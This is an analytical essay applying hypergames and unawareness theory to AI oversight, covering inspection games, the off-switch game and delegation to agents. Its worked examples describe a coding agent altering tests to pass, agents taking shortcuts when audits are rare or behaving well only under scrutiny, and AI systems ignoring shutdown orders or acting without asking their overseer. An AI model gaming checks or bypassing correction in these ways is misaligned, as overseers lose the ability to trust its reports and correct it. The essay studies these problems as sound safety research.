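HEU stands for hypergame expected utility, $s$ is the planner's strategy, and $\text{EU}$ is its expected payoff. $g$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures what Trencsenyi and colleagues call the "fear of being outguessed". The planner relies entirely on the forecast when $g$ is 0 and entirely on the worst case when $g$ is 1. In a second version of the mall example, guards and cameras make an ambush look less likely, and going straight in moves ahead, scoring −1.98 against −2.01, but only until $g$ passes about 0.015.

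The survey by Trencsenyi and colleagues contains a table like this for rock-paper-scissors. The planner assigns a probability of one half to the opponent being unable to play scissors, and splits the rest between equilibrium play and the habits of real online players. If an opponent without scissors chooses rock and paper equally often, as the survey assumes, the planner's best choice is paper, with an expected value of about 0.25 if a win counts 1 and a loss −1. Playing all three moves equally often has an expected value of 0 against any opponent, and becomes the better choice when $g$ passes 0.2.

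But an opponent who sees only rock and paper should always choose paper. If the planner assumes this, the planner's best choice changes to scissors, worth about 0.5. Vane's form allows either assumption, and the planner has to decide which one to enter. The forecast therefore requires predicting how the opponent will act, as well as identifying the opponent's picture of the game.

Now take an overseer of the coding agent who gives a 5% chance to altered tests and expects the agent to solve the task otherwise. Accepting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, and reviewing is worth 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 3 = 7.45. The worst cases are −20 and −3, so

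$$\text{HEU(accept)} = 8.5 - 28.5g, \qquad \text{HEU(review)} = 7.45 - 10.45g.$$

The overseer should switch from accepting to reviewing when $g$, the fear of being outguessed, exceeds 1.05/18.05, or about 0.06. The threshold is this low because accepting altered tests is much worse than any other outcome in the table.

Raising the fear term's weight $g$ has the same effect here as raising the probability of altered tests, because both options have their worst case in the same column. The overseer switches when that probability has gone from 5% to 2/19, which is also the value at which an overseer with no fear term would switch. The same holds in Vane's mall, where one column contains every option's worst score. The fear term has a distinct effect only when different options have their worst scores in different columns, as in rock-paper-scissors.

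Vane's method was also designed for zero-sum games, where one side gains what the other loses. *Using Hypergames to Increase Planned Payoff and Reduce Risk* (Vane and Lehner, 2002) covers two players who meet once in such a game. Equilibrium play then guarantees a player at least the equilibrium payoff on average, whatever the opponent does. The coding game is not zero-sum, so equilibrium play lacks this guarantee. An overseer who follows the equilibrium strategy and reviews a quarter of the time gets −15.75 on average if the agent always alters the tests, compared with −3 from reviewing everything.

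This overseer can enter the 5% only if it has already thought of altered tests. The overseer in the hypergame hasn't, and Vane's formula doesn't help it. The worst outcome in that overseer's two-column table is a reported failure, which is worth 2 if it accepts and 0 if it reviews. It will accept at every value of $g$, including 1. Vane wanted the worst-case term to allow for the incompleteness of any plan, but the formula takes the worst case only from the outcomes the planner has listed.

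### Working backwards from an outcome

Trencsenyi's program works in the opposite direction, searching for beliefs that would make an observed outcome rational. It first generates every subjective game that contains the move a player made. It then discards those that fail a chosen test, such as the strong or weak version of hyper Nash equilibrium, or that violate any other limits the analyst sets. Finally, it combines the remaining games into hypergames. Trencsenyi wrote it in answer-set programming, in which the user states conditions as logical rules and a solver returns every combination that meets them.

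The main case is cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Trencsenyi assumes both players know the available moves and looks only for different preferences, which he limits to four attitudes from the sociologist Tom Burns.

| Attitude | Outcomes from best to worst |
|---|---|
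| **Self-interested** | only I defect, both cooperate, both defect, only I cooperate |
| **Altruistic** | only I cooperate, both cooperate, both defect, only I defect |
| **Hostile** | only I defect, both defect, both cooperate, only I cooperate |
| **Cooperative** | both cooperate, only I defect, both defect, only I cooperate |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if both players would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one. Of the four attitudes, only the altruistic and cooperative ones meet this condition. A player's subjective game consists of its own attitude and the one it attributes to the other player, so 4 of the 16 possible games meet the condition for both players. Pairing any two of these games, one per player, makes mutual cooperation a strong equilibrium, which gives 16 hypergames at level 2. At level 1, Trencsenyi has players assume that others share their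 attitude, which leaves 4 hypergames.

He also runs the program on the fall of France. He fixes the French table and all the payoffs in advance, and the program searches for a German picture in which attacking through the Ardennes is rational. It finds one, in which moving north is the only French option. In other words, the Germans had predicted the French move, which Bennett and Dando had already assumed in 1979. The search usefully checks that no other German picture fits, but the analyst had supplied nearly all of the explanation.

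### What would count against a hypergame?

With Trencsenyi's procedure, an analyst who chooses the players' pictures after the event can make any outcome of any game a strong equilibrium, unless further limits apply. Trencsenyi's German picture leaves France with a single option, so the rules evidently permit such pictures. The analyst can then give each player a picture that contains only the moves the players actually made. Nobody has an alternative in these pictures, so the outcome is a strong equilibrium. Any explanation of the outcome therefore has to come entirely from the limits that the analyst adds.

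One reply is to restrict the permitted beliefs in advance, as Trencsenyi does with the four attitudes. This does rule out some explanations, since only 16 of the 256 ways to combine the two players' subjective games make mutual cooperation a strong equilibrium. But the four attitudes could have explained any outcome. Repeating the test by hand for the outcomes that Trencsenyi leaves out shows that mutual defection is a strong equilibrium in 81 of the 256 combinations, and each of the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates is a strong equilibrium in 4.

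The level 1 version is stricter because players must assume that others share their attitude. No combination of attitudes then makes one-sided cooperation a strong equilibrium, so observing it would count against the model. The weak test allows this outcome, because a self-interested player and an altruist can produce it by each following their own picture of the game. The model's predictions therefore depend heavily on which test the analyst applies, as well as on the list of permitted beliefs. The analyst also needs to base that list on something other than the outcome. A review checklist written before the incident, for example, would be good evidence of which actions an overseer had in mind.

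A better reply is to predict before observing. If an auditor later checks the overseer's next twenty accepted tasks, the versions of the coding example predict different results. The level 2 model predicts that all twenty have altered tests, so a single honest solution would refute it as written. The level 1 model, taking the 2/19 literally, predicts about two. Three altered tasks in a row would then have a probability of about one in 860, while twenty honest ones would have a probability of about 11% and would be only weak evidence against the model. These predictions depend on the payoffs as well as the beliefs, and an analyst who adjusts the payoffs after every failure is again explaining results only after seeing them. A hypergame can be refuted like any other model if its payoffs and pictures are fixed beforehand, but most of the early hypergame studies did not test their models this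 way.

### Who knows the base game?

Trencsenyi's program takes the base game as an input, so it can detect that an overseer overlooked altered tests only if someone has already included altering tests in that game. In Sasaki and Kijima's version, the analyst builds the base game by taking each player's actions and payoffs from that player's own picture of the game. They note that this method fails when a player's picture leaves out an action and the player therefore has no payoff for it, as with the overseer and altered tests.

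The analyst can treat the base game as their own picture, which may also be wrong. "The overseer is mistaken" then means that the overseer's table differs from the analyst's on a point where the analyst has better evidence. This seems right, and it leaves most of the method unchanged. Analysts in other fields also compare people's beliefs with the best account they have, without claiming that it is final.

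It does limit what an analyst can conclude. Solving the coding example shows what follows if the agent has a third action that the overseer does not know about, but it gives no reason to think that there are three actions rather than four. If the agent prefers a fourth action that the analyst has also missed, the analyst will be right that the overseer's picture is incomplete but will still predict the wrong outcome.

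## Mistakes about what the other side wants

The overseer in the coding example went wrong because its table lacked a column. Two sides can also agree on the players and actions but have different games in mind, because each is wrong about the other's payoffs. Some of these errors are harmless, like the one about French preferences in the 1940 example. In other games, even a small error changes what people do.

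### Customs officers and a traveller

*Mixed Extension of Hypergames*, by Sasaki and colleagues, describes a traveller who brings wine into a country, either within the legal limit or above it. Customs officers decide whether to check. The traveller gains by smuggling if nobody checks, but a smuggler who is checked loses the wine and pays a fine. The officers mainly want to avoid missing a smuggler, and would also like to save the cost of checking. The traveller's payoff is listed first.

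| | Customs check | Customs do not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Traveller smuggles** | −35, −1 | 15, −10 |
| **Traveller stays legal** | 9, 0 | 9, 10 |

As in the coding example, the only equilibrium is mixed. Let $p$ be the probability of smuggling and $q$ the probability of a check. The traveller gets $15 - 50q$ from smuggling and 9 from staying legal, and these are equal when $q = 6/50$, or 12%. Customs gets $-p$ from checking and $10 - 20p$ from not checking, and these are equal when $p = 10/19$, or about 53%.

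Now suppose each side misjudges the other. The traveller is wrong by $a$ about what a check is worth to customs, so the customs payoffs in the first column of its table are $-1+a$ and $a$. Customs are wrong by $b$ about what undetected smuggling is worth, so their table has $15+b$ in place of 15. In the hyper Nash equilibrium, each side follows its own table, and the rates are

$$p = \frac{10-a}{19}, \qquad q = \frac{6+b}{50+b}.$$

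A negative $a$ means the traveller overestimates the cost of checks, and a negative $b$ means customs underestimate the temptation to smuggle. The formulas hold while $a$ is between −9 and 10 and $b$ is above −6. If $b$ falls below −6, for example, customs think smuggling is never worthwhile, so they stop checking.

Sasaki and colleagues generalise this in their derivation theorem. If a two-player hypergame has a single mixed hyper Nash equilibrium, that equilibrium is also the ordinary equilibrium of a composite game in which each player has the payoffs the other attributes to it. Neither player has this composite game in mind. To predict how often customs check, an analyst needs to know the payoffs customs believe the traveller has, not the traveller's real payoffs.

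Their continuity theorem also shows that the rates change smoothly as the errors grow. Older hypergame studies used only preference rankings, so an error had no effect until it changed someone's ranking. Here any error in $a$ or $b$, however small, changes behaviour.

The table below works out some cases. In the last one, the traveller has noticed how rarely customs check.

| | Smuggling | Checks | Traveller gets on average | Customs get on average |
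|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No errors** | 53% | 12% | 9 | −0.5 |
| **Customs underrate the temptation ($b = -3$)** | 53% | 6.4% | 10.5 | −0.5 |
| **Traveller overrates the cost of checks ($a = -5$)** | 79% | 12% | 9 | −5.2 |
| **$b = -3$, and the traveller notices** | 100% | 6.4% | 11.8 | −9.4 |

In the second and third rows, the side that makes the mistake loses nothing, like the overseer of the coding agent at level 1, while the other side's payoff changes. But a traveller who noticed that customs had halved their checks would smuggle every time, because smuggling would earn about 11.8 and staying legal only 9.

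Sasaki and colleagues advise customs to make travellers think that checks are cheap, for example by publicising a strict attitude to smuggling, because a higher $a$ means less smuggling in their model. Their explanation is that travellers who overrate the cost of checks will expect fewer of them, but this isn't what happens in the model. The traveller's own table gives a check rate of 6/50 whatever $a$ is, so travellers who change their minds about the cost of checks still expect the same number of them. They smuggle less only because the equilibrium requires a smuggling rate that would leave customs indifferent between checking and not checking. A publicised crackdown may well work because people then expect more checks, but the model isn't evidence for this.

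### Auditing an AI system's work

Suppose the traveller is an AI agent that either does a task properly or takes a shortcut, and customs is an overseer that either audits the result or accepts it. With the payoffs above, if the overseer underrates the appeal of shortcuts by 3, it audits 6.4% of the work when it should audit 12%. The model therefore suggests that an overseer that audits too little is wrong about what the agent wants. It also implies that the overseer's costs have no effect on the audit rate, as long as they don't change the order of its preferences. This is hard to believe of a real company, which would surely audit less if audits became more expensive.

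*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) analyses a similar game between an auditor and an AI system that solves problems. A larger penalty for the solver lowers the equilibrium audit rate and leaves the rate of cheating unchanged, a result known as the paradox of penalties. In the customs example, raising the smuggler's loss from 35 to 70 lowers the check rate from 12% to about 7%, while 53% of travellers still smuggle. The paper cites laboratory experiments in which inspectors checked less when punishments rose, as the equilibrium predicts, but offenders responded to the punishments more than it predicts.

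It is less clear what would count as a penalty for an AI agent. During training, a failed audit can lower the score that shapes the system's later behaviour. After release, if nobody retrains the system on its audit results, a failed audit may have no effect on how the system handles the next task. Suppose the overseer assumes that a failed audit is worth −35 to the agent when it is really worth 0. At an audit rate of 12%, a shortcut is then worth 13.2 to the agent, while honest work is worth 9. The overseer would have to audit 40% of the work to make honest work equally attractive. If a failed audit were worth 9 or more, even auditing everything would not make honest work the better choice.

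The paradox of penalties makes this mistake worse. An overseer who doubles a penalty and follows the equilibrium will audit less. If the agent doesn't care about the penalty, the overseer has reduced audits without gaining any deterrence.

The model also assumes that both sides can act at random, which language models have found difficult. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, gave models a version of matching pennies with unequal payoffs. The models could work out the right probabilities but failed to follow them when choosing. When a nearly identical game was about a startup competing with an established company, the models were much less likely to look for the equilibrium and instead tried to guess what the other side would think. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) used a game based on an old Chinese story about a horse race, in which the best strategy is to be as unpredictable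 as possible. Weaker models played predictably whatever the prompt. Stronger ones could randomise, especially when told that random play was the equilibrium, but against weak opponents they stopped randomising and exploited the opponents' patterns instead. These experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The model can apply even if the agent doesn't randomize. A rate of 10/19 could describe an agent that takes shortcuts on some kinds of task and never on others, provided the overseer can't tell which kinds. If the overseer can tell, it should audit those tasks. The overseer can easily carry out its side of the equilibrium, since any computer can select work at random. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits in addition to those triggered by warning signs, because agents may otherwise learn to behave well only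 when they predict scrutiny.

### The off-switch game

In an inspection game the two sides want different things. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a case in which an AI system and its human overseer both want what is best for the overseer, but only the overseer knows what that is. The system is considering an action worth $U$ to the overseer. It can act at once, bypassing the overseer, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the overseer to either allow it or switch the system off.

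Suppose the AI system thinks that $U$ is equally likely to be 10 or −10. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, and so is switching itself off. If the AI system waits, a rational overseer allows the action when $U$ is 10 and stops it when $U$ is −10, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The AI system gains by deferring because the overseer's decision depends on information that the AI system lacks.

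In general, let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the overseer allows an action worth $U$. The AI system's incentive to defer is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative if the overseer is rational. If the AI system also thinks the action could be either good or bad, $\Delta$ is strictly positive, even if the system is nearly sure the action is good.

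An overseer who makes mistakes weakens this incentive. Suppose the AI system gives probability $p$ to the action being worth 10 and $1-p$ to its being worth −10, and expects the overseer to choose wrongly with probability $e$. Waiting is then worth $10p - 10e$ and acting is worth $20p - 10$, so waiting is better than acting when

$$e < 1 - p.$$

The AI system should ask before acting if it thinks it is more likely to be wrong than the overseer is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any belief about $U$ and any pattern of human error. In this framework, the AI system compares the value of the good actions the overseer would wrongly block with the harm of the bad actions the overseer would rightly stop.

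Refusing to defer can therefore be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They add that designers can't solve the problem by making the AI system as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. They advise designers to give it as much uncertainty as the evidence justifies.

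### Sure and wrong

If an AI system is certain that an action is worth 10, it has nothing to learn from the overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that waiting is then optimal only if the overseer is perfectly rational. If the overseer errs a tenth of the time, waiting is worth only 9, so the AI system acts.

This does no harm if the AI system is right. But suppose the action is really worth −10. The two sides agree on who is playing and what each can do, but the action is worth 10 in the AI system's subjective game and −10 in the overseer's. If the AI system acts, the overseer loses 10. If it waited, the overseer would stop it nine times in ten and lose only 1 on average. The AI system expects an overseer to stop it only by mistake, so it would interpret a justified intervention as an error.

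*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a worked example of a programming error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.) The AI system chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal odds, depending on what the human wants. In 10% of cases, the programmers got a sign wrong, and the AI system values the −50 outcome at 54. It then takes the risky option whatever the human recommends. The error coincides with the bad outcome 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the average payoff. The remaining cases can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

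Letting the human order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty system expects to do better by ignoring the order. Carey notes that a wrong prior (starting beliefs) about what the human wants could cause the same problem. The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still holds, but it assumes that the AI system's beliefs are correct, and people want an off switch largely for cases where something in the system is wrong.

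Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that even a small chance of misleading human signals is enough to stop an AI from deferring. For example, an AI assistant might think a hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure she would want the booking. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer is always right. If she answers wrongly more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking is better.

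The 1.2% depends on Neth's assumption that the user is as likely to reject a wonderful hotel as a mediocre one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, using

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a higher $\beta$ means more errors. With $\beta = 5$, Neth's user would be wrong about 6% of the time, yet asking would still be worth slightly more than booking, at about 40.2 against 40. Neth's threshold is thus too pessimistic for people who are careful about important decisions. It may be about right for someone who approves requests without reading them.

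Neth accepts that an AI system with good evidence and a reasonable prior should sometimes overrule a confused human. But he points out that the off-switch game was meant to spare designers the task of writing down exactly what people want. Writing down the right prior over what people want is probably just as hard. This seems to be the strongest point in the paper, and it doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

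An AI system can also be impossible to correct even when it is uncertain. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The first shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, and then the robot places the last one.

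Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the second. A block at the side is the only correct move for the first shape and one of two correct moves for the second, so it is only moderate evidence for the first. A robot that gave the first shape a probability of 0.3 raises that to 0.46 after seeing the side block, still favours the second, and puts its own block on top. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot becomes sure of the second shape and adds the side block, so it completes the second shape in both cases.

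Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot should treat each of the person's moves as a deliberate signal. A person who wanted the second shape could have placed a block on top, so a block at the side must mean the first. If both sides reason perfectly, the robot will identify the right shape whatever it believed beforehand. But the person has to know the convention. Someone who wants the second shape and happens to start with the side block will now get the first. The proposal lets people correct the robot, but it also creates a new risk that the robot will misread an ordinary move as a signal.

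### Private information without a mistake

An AI system that doesn't ask its overseer may have no false beliefs. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), each side sees something that the other can't. In the main example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files from a user's computer. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is a legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has the following value for both of them, and not running it is worth 0.

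| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. A user with version 1.0 should refuse, since running the code is worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 should agree, since it is worth 2. The average payoff is then 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

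The user is rational, both sides want the same thing, and the game is common knowledge. The assistant still bypasses the user half the time, and on version 2.0 this includes running legacy code that a fully informed user would have stopped. A hypergame would be the wrong explanation because the two sides differ only in what they have observed, as with the chief executive in Tong's example. An observer could easily mistake the assistant's behavior for overconfidence or a misunderstanding of what the user wants.

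Giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less often. Garber and colleagues describe a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the user sees only the first digit, the assistant always asks in the best pair of strategies, and the average payoff is 1. If the user sees the full version number, the assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking in the best pair, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. The extra information lets the user and assistant avoid the worst combination and no others, but only if the assistant sometimes acts without asking.

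Garber and colleagues leave to future work the case in which the human and the AI system start with different priors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also assumes that the prior is common knowledge. In this model, the AI system learns a fallible human's preferences from the human's choices. The paper finds that the system leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences. Neither model covers the case in which the AI system has the wrong prior and the overseer doesn't know this.

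### Shutdown that does not depend on beliefs

Carey's own response to wrong beliefs is to stop relying on them. If the AI system in the example with the sign error must obey a shutdown instruction, the human can recommend the safe option and order a shutdown if the system doesn't take it. This policy is worth 1 when the system works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. It fails if the system can avoid the situations where the instruction applies, since a faulty system would expect to gain by doing so. A large reward for shutting down causes the opposite problem, because even a working system will then shut itself down unnecessarily.

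Later work tries to build deference into the AI system's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds separate rewards for obeying the human and for keeping the off switch working, in a setting based on the partially observable game. It also shows that an AI system can be beneficial without accepting correction, and vice versa. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) argues that the original off-switch result requires an AI system that already tries to serve human preferences, and that building one is an unsolved problem. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the system accepts shutdown.

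With these methods, the AI system's decision to defer depends less on what it believes its overseer wants. The designers still have to write the new goals correctly, and a sign error in a reward for obedience could be as damaging as the one in Carey's example. Carey therefore argues for a shutdown module that is separate from the rest of the system and small enough for people to verify.

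## Actions one side has not thought of

Designers who write down a prior over what people want may get it wrong, but they can list some possibilities. The overseer in the coding example has never thought of altered tests, so it has not assigned them a probability. Economists and logicians call this unawareness. Schipper (2013), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, describes it as a lack of conception rather than of information.

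A hypergame treats a player who is unaware of an action the same as one who has dismissed it, and the two may well make the same move. But they differ in what they can bet on, insure against or put in a contract, and in how they react when someone tells them about the action.

### How unawareness differs from a low probability

One overseer of the coding agent might think there is a 1% chance that the agent will alter the tests, a second might be certain that it won't, and a third might never have thought of that possibility.

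| | Gives altered tests 1% | Gives altered tests 0% | Unaware of altered tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ticket that pays 100 if the agent alters the tests** | worth 1 | worth 0 | has no price |
| **Ticket that pays 100 if it does not** | worth 99 | worth 100 | has no price |
| **Insurance against altered tests** | buys it if it is cheap enough | sees no reason to buy it | does not think to ask for it |
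| **Contract with the agent's supplier** | can name altered tests | can name them but sees no need | can use only general wording |
| **Somebody mentions altered tests** | already had them in mind | already had them in mind | has a new possibility to consider |

Schipper defines unawareness through choices. An event is null for a person if changing what they would receive in that event never changes their choices. Someone who is unaware of an event treats both the event and its opposite as null, while someone who gives the event zero probability treats only the event as null. No probability can describe an unaware overseer, because the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1 and so can't both be zero.

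It is hard to check directly whether someone is unaware of altered tests, since a ticket that mentions them makes its reader aware of them. In Schipper's example, an investor considering buying a firm may perceive only some of its opportunities and liabilities, depending partly on whether she has read the fine print. If the price she would pay stays the same however a clause about some liability is rewritten, she may well be unaware of that liability.

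An insurer may know of risks that a customer has never considered. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) describes earlier work in which such an insurer has an incentive to mention only some of those risks in the contract.

General wording in a contract gives only limited protection against events that one side has not thought of. In *Games with Unawareness*, Feinberg (2020) describes a baker who delivers goods to a café on Mondays for a price of 5. If something unforeseen prevents this, she delivers on Tuesday and still gets 5. One Monday the café owner sees unexpected roadworks that have a 50% chance of ruining the delivery. If he calls the baker, she will wait until Tuesday, and he will lose 2 by paying 5 for goods that are then worth only 3 to him. If he says nothing, she will try to deliver on Monday, and he will gain 2 or lose 2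 with equal probability. He therefore stays silent. The baker would have made 3 if he had called, and now makes 0 on average. Her contract covers roadworks without naming them, but she can't use the clause in time because she is unaware of them.

Someone who learns of a new possibility has to revise the probabilities of the old ones. Francetich and Schipper use a principle called reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the old probabilities in the same proportion to each other unless the news rules some of the old possibilities out, but doesn't determine the probability of the new one. Suppose an overseer thought there was an 80% chance that the agent would solve the task and a 20% chance that it would report failure. If the overseer now thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent will alter the tests, the other figures become 72% and 18%.

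A person's picture of the game can leave out things they are able to conceive of. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes being able to conceive of something from attending to it and from having worked it out. In the Sherlock Holmes story about the dog that did nothing in the night, Inspector Gregory could easily have thought about the dog's silence but wasn't attending to it. Similarly, an engineer may know that agents can edit test files but forget this while writing a review checklist. Another engineer may know every permission an agent has but not have worked out what two of them allow in combination. A reminder is enough for the first engineer, but the second has to make the effort to work out the combinations.

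### Games with several trees

A game tree shows a game move by move. Each node is a point where a player chooses, each branch is an action, and the payoffs are at the ends. A player's information set is the group of nodes the player cannot tell apart when choosing. In an ordinary game, this set always includes the node that play has reached.

To represent unawareness, the modeller draws the full tree and then poorer versions of it, which lack some actions and everything that follows from them. Write $T' \preceq T$ if $T'$ is the same as $T$ or poorer. When play reaches a node $n$ in tree $T$, the information set of player $i$ satisfies

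$$h_i(n) \subseteq T' \quad \text{for some } T' \preceq T.$$

A player's information set can lie in a poorer tree than the one being played. The player then reasons about the poorer tree and chooses an action there, and that action takes effect in the full tree. The player cannot suppose that anyone else knows of an action the poorer tree lacks, and does not expect to discover one. If someone tells the player about a missing action, the player's information set moves to a richer tree.

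Schipper (2021) notes in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* that players in games with unawareness can miss features of the game but cannot have delusions. Hypergames allow delusions too, so a burglar's picture of the game may include an alarm that the house does not have.

Feinberg starts from a collection of ordinary games rather than a set of trees. One game is the modeller's, another is the game as Alice sees it, another is the game as Alice thinks Bob sees it, and so on. The collection resembles a hypergame with unlimited levels, but Feinberg adds conditions that keep the views consistent. One condition is that if Alice thinks Bob is considering an action, she must be considering it too. Feinberg extends both Nash equilibrium and rationalizability to these collections, and shows what can happen when a player is wrong about another player's awareness. In the game below,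 Alice's payoff comes first.

| | Bob plays X | Bob plays Y | Bob plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays A** | 0, 2 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Alice plays B** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Alice plays C** | 1, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

The only equilibrium of the full game is B with X, which gives each player 2. Alice believes that Bob doesn't know about C. Without C, the best equilibrium for both is A with Y, so she expects Bob to play Y and plays C to get 4. But Bob knows about C, and he knows that Alice thinks he doesn't. He expects her to play C and plays Z, so Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 1. Both players know every action, but both do worse than at the equilibrium of the full game.

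Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, describe the game from each player's point of view at every node, so that awareness can change during play. They treat the same person as a separate player for each version of the game that person might believe in. In their generalized Nash equilibrium, each of these players plays a best response within the version it believes in, and they prove that such an equilibrium always exists. In their example, player A can end the game with 1 for each side or pass the move to player B. B then has one action that gives A 2 and B 3, and another that gives A 0 and B 2. Suppose A thinks B is unaware of the better action with probability $p$. Passing gives A an expected payoff of $2(1-p)$, so A passes only if $p$ is below one half. If $p$ is higher, A ends the game and both get 1, even if B knew about the better action. Rêgo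 and Halpern (2007), in *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, extend the approach to sequential equilibrium, a stricter kind of equilibrium for games played in stages.

Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper published the framework of richer and poorer trees in 2013. They rejected equilibrium for such games in favor of a form of rationalizability in which players keep believing that others are rational as long as the moves they have seen allow it. Francetich and Schipper's reason is that people in a novel situation usually have no established convention of play to rely on. Sasaki's *Knowledge Transfer as a Rational Choice* adapts one of their examples, in which two people choose concerts separately. Both would do best to meet at the Mozart concert, but one of them has heard only about the Bach and Stravinsky concerts. Either choice is rationalizable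 for him, so the other player cannot be sure where he will go. She gets 4 from meeting at Mozart and at most 3 otherwise, so she should tell him about the Mozart concert if doing so lowers her payoff by less than 1.

Rationalizability seems a better choice than equilibrium for a first encounter with an unfamiliar AI agent, because neither side has had a chance to learn what the other does. It predicts less, but the extra precision of an equilibrium prediction would be unjustified.

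### A principal who does not know of one action

In the first example in Schipper's *Discovery and Equilibrium*, a principal can do some work herself or delegate it to an agent. If she delegates, the agent chooses among three actions, but the principal knows of only two and does not suspect a third. The agent has three branches in the full game tree and two in a poorer tree, and the principal's initial information set lies in the poorer tree.

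In that tree, delegating gives the principal more than doing the work herself, whichever of the two actions the agent takes, so she delegates without needing an opinion about the agent's aims. The agent knows the full tree, which includes a third action that she has not thought of. It takes that action because it gets 10, more than from either of the others, and the principal gets 0. This outcome is a strategic surprise in the strict sense because her tree did not contain it. If she had known of the action, she would have predicted that the agent would take it and done the work herself.

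Every solution method in the literature gives this answer, because each player has one action that is best whatever the other does. The example is close to the simplest formal model of delegating to an AI agent, with one decision to delegate, one decision by the agent and one action missing from the principal's picture. In the coding example, the agent's behaviour depended on whether it knew what the overseer had overlooked. Here it does not, because the agent moves after the principal has delegated and so has nothing to predict. In Schipper's version the agent knows that the principal is unaware, but it would take the same action if it assumed that she had foreseen everything. An agent can therefore badly surprise an overseer without intending to exploit the overseer's ignorance.

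Economists who study delegation usually focus on a different problem. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies their standard theory to an AI system that hands out subtasks to other AI systems. One of its main concerns is hidden action, where the principal knows what the agent might do but cannot observe what it does after delegation. Schipper's principal sees the action once the agent has taken it, but did not know beforehand that it was possible. Better monitoring would solve hidden action, but it would have helped Schipper's principal only if it had let her step in before the agent finished.

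In the example, being unaware of the third action can lead to the same outcome as giving it a low probability. Suppose that doing the work herself is worth 4 to the principal, and that delegating is worth 5 if the agent has only the two familiar actions and 0 if it also has the third. A principal who believes with probability $q$ that the agent has the third action expects $5(1-q)$ from delegating. If $q$ is below 20%, she delegates, just as an unaware principal would, and gets 0 if the agent does have the action. But because she has thought of the action, she can take precautions before delegating, such as asking the agent's supplier about it, forbidding it in the contract or watching for it.

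### Knowing that something may be missing

People who have been surprised before may suspect that their picture of the game is still incomplete, even though they can't say what is missing. This suspicion is called awareness of unawareness. Halpern and Rêgo model it by adding a "virtual" move to the player's tree. The player does not know what the move is, so the tree replaces everything that might follow it with the player's estimate of how things would turn out. They compare this to a chess program that searches to a certain depth and then scores the position. The player can also be wrong to include a virtual move, since the other side may have no such move.

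The coding overseer could add a column called "something else" to its original table. Let $s$ be the probability of that column, $x$ the overseer's payoff in it from accepting the work, and $y$ the payoff from reviewing it. The two choices are then worth

$$\text{accept: } 10(1-s) + xs, \qquad \text{review: } 8(1-s) + ys.$$

If $y$ is greater than $x$, reviewing is better when $s > 2/(2 + y - x)$. If it isn't, reviewing is never better.

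| What the overseer assumes about "something else" | $x$ | $y$ | Review is better when $s$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **As harmful as altered tests, and a review catches it** | −20 | −3 | 10.5% |
| **Five times as harmful, and a review catches it** | −100 | −3 | 2% |
| **As harmful as altered tests, but a reviewer would not recognise it** | −20 | −22 | never |
| **Harmless, such as an unusual way to solve the task** | 10 | 8 | never |

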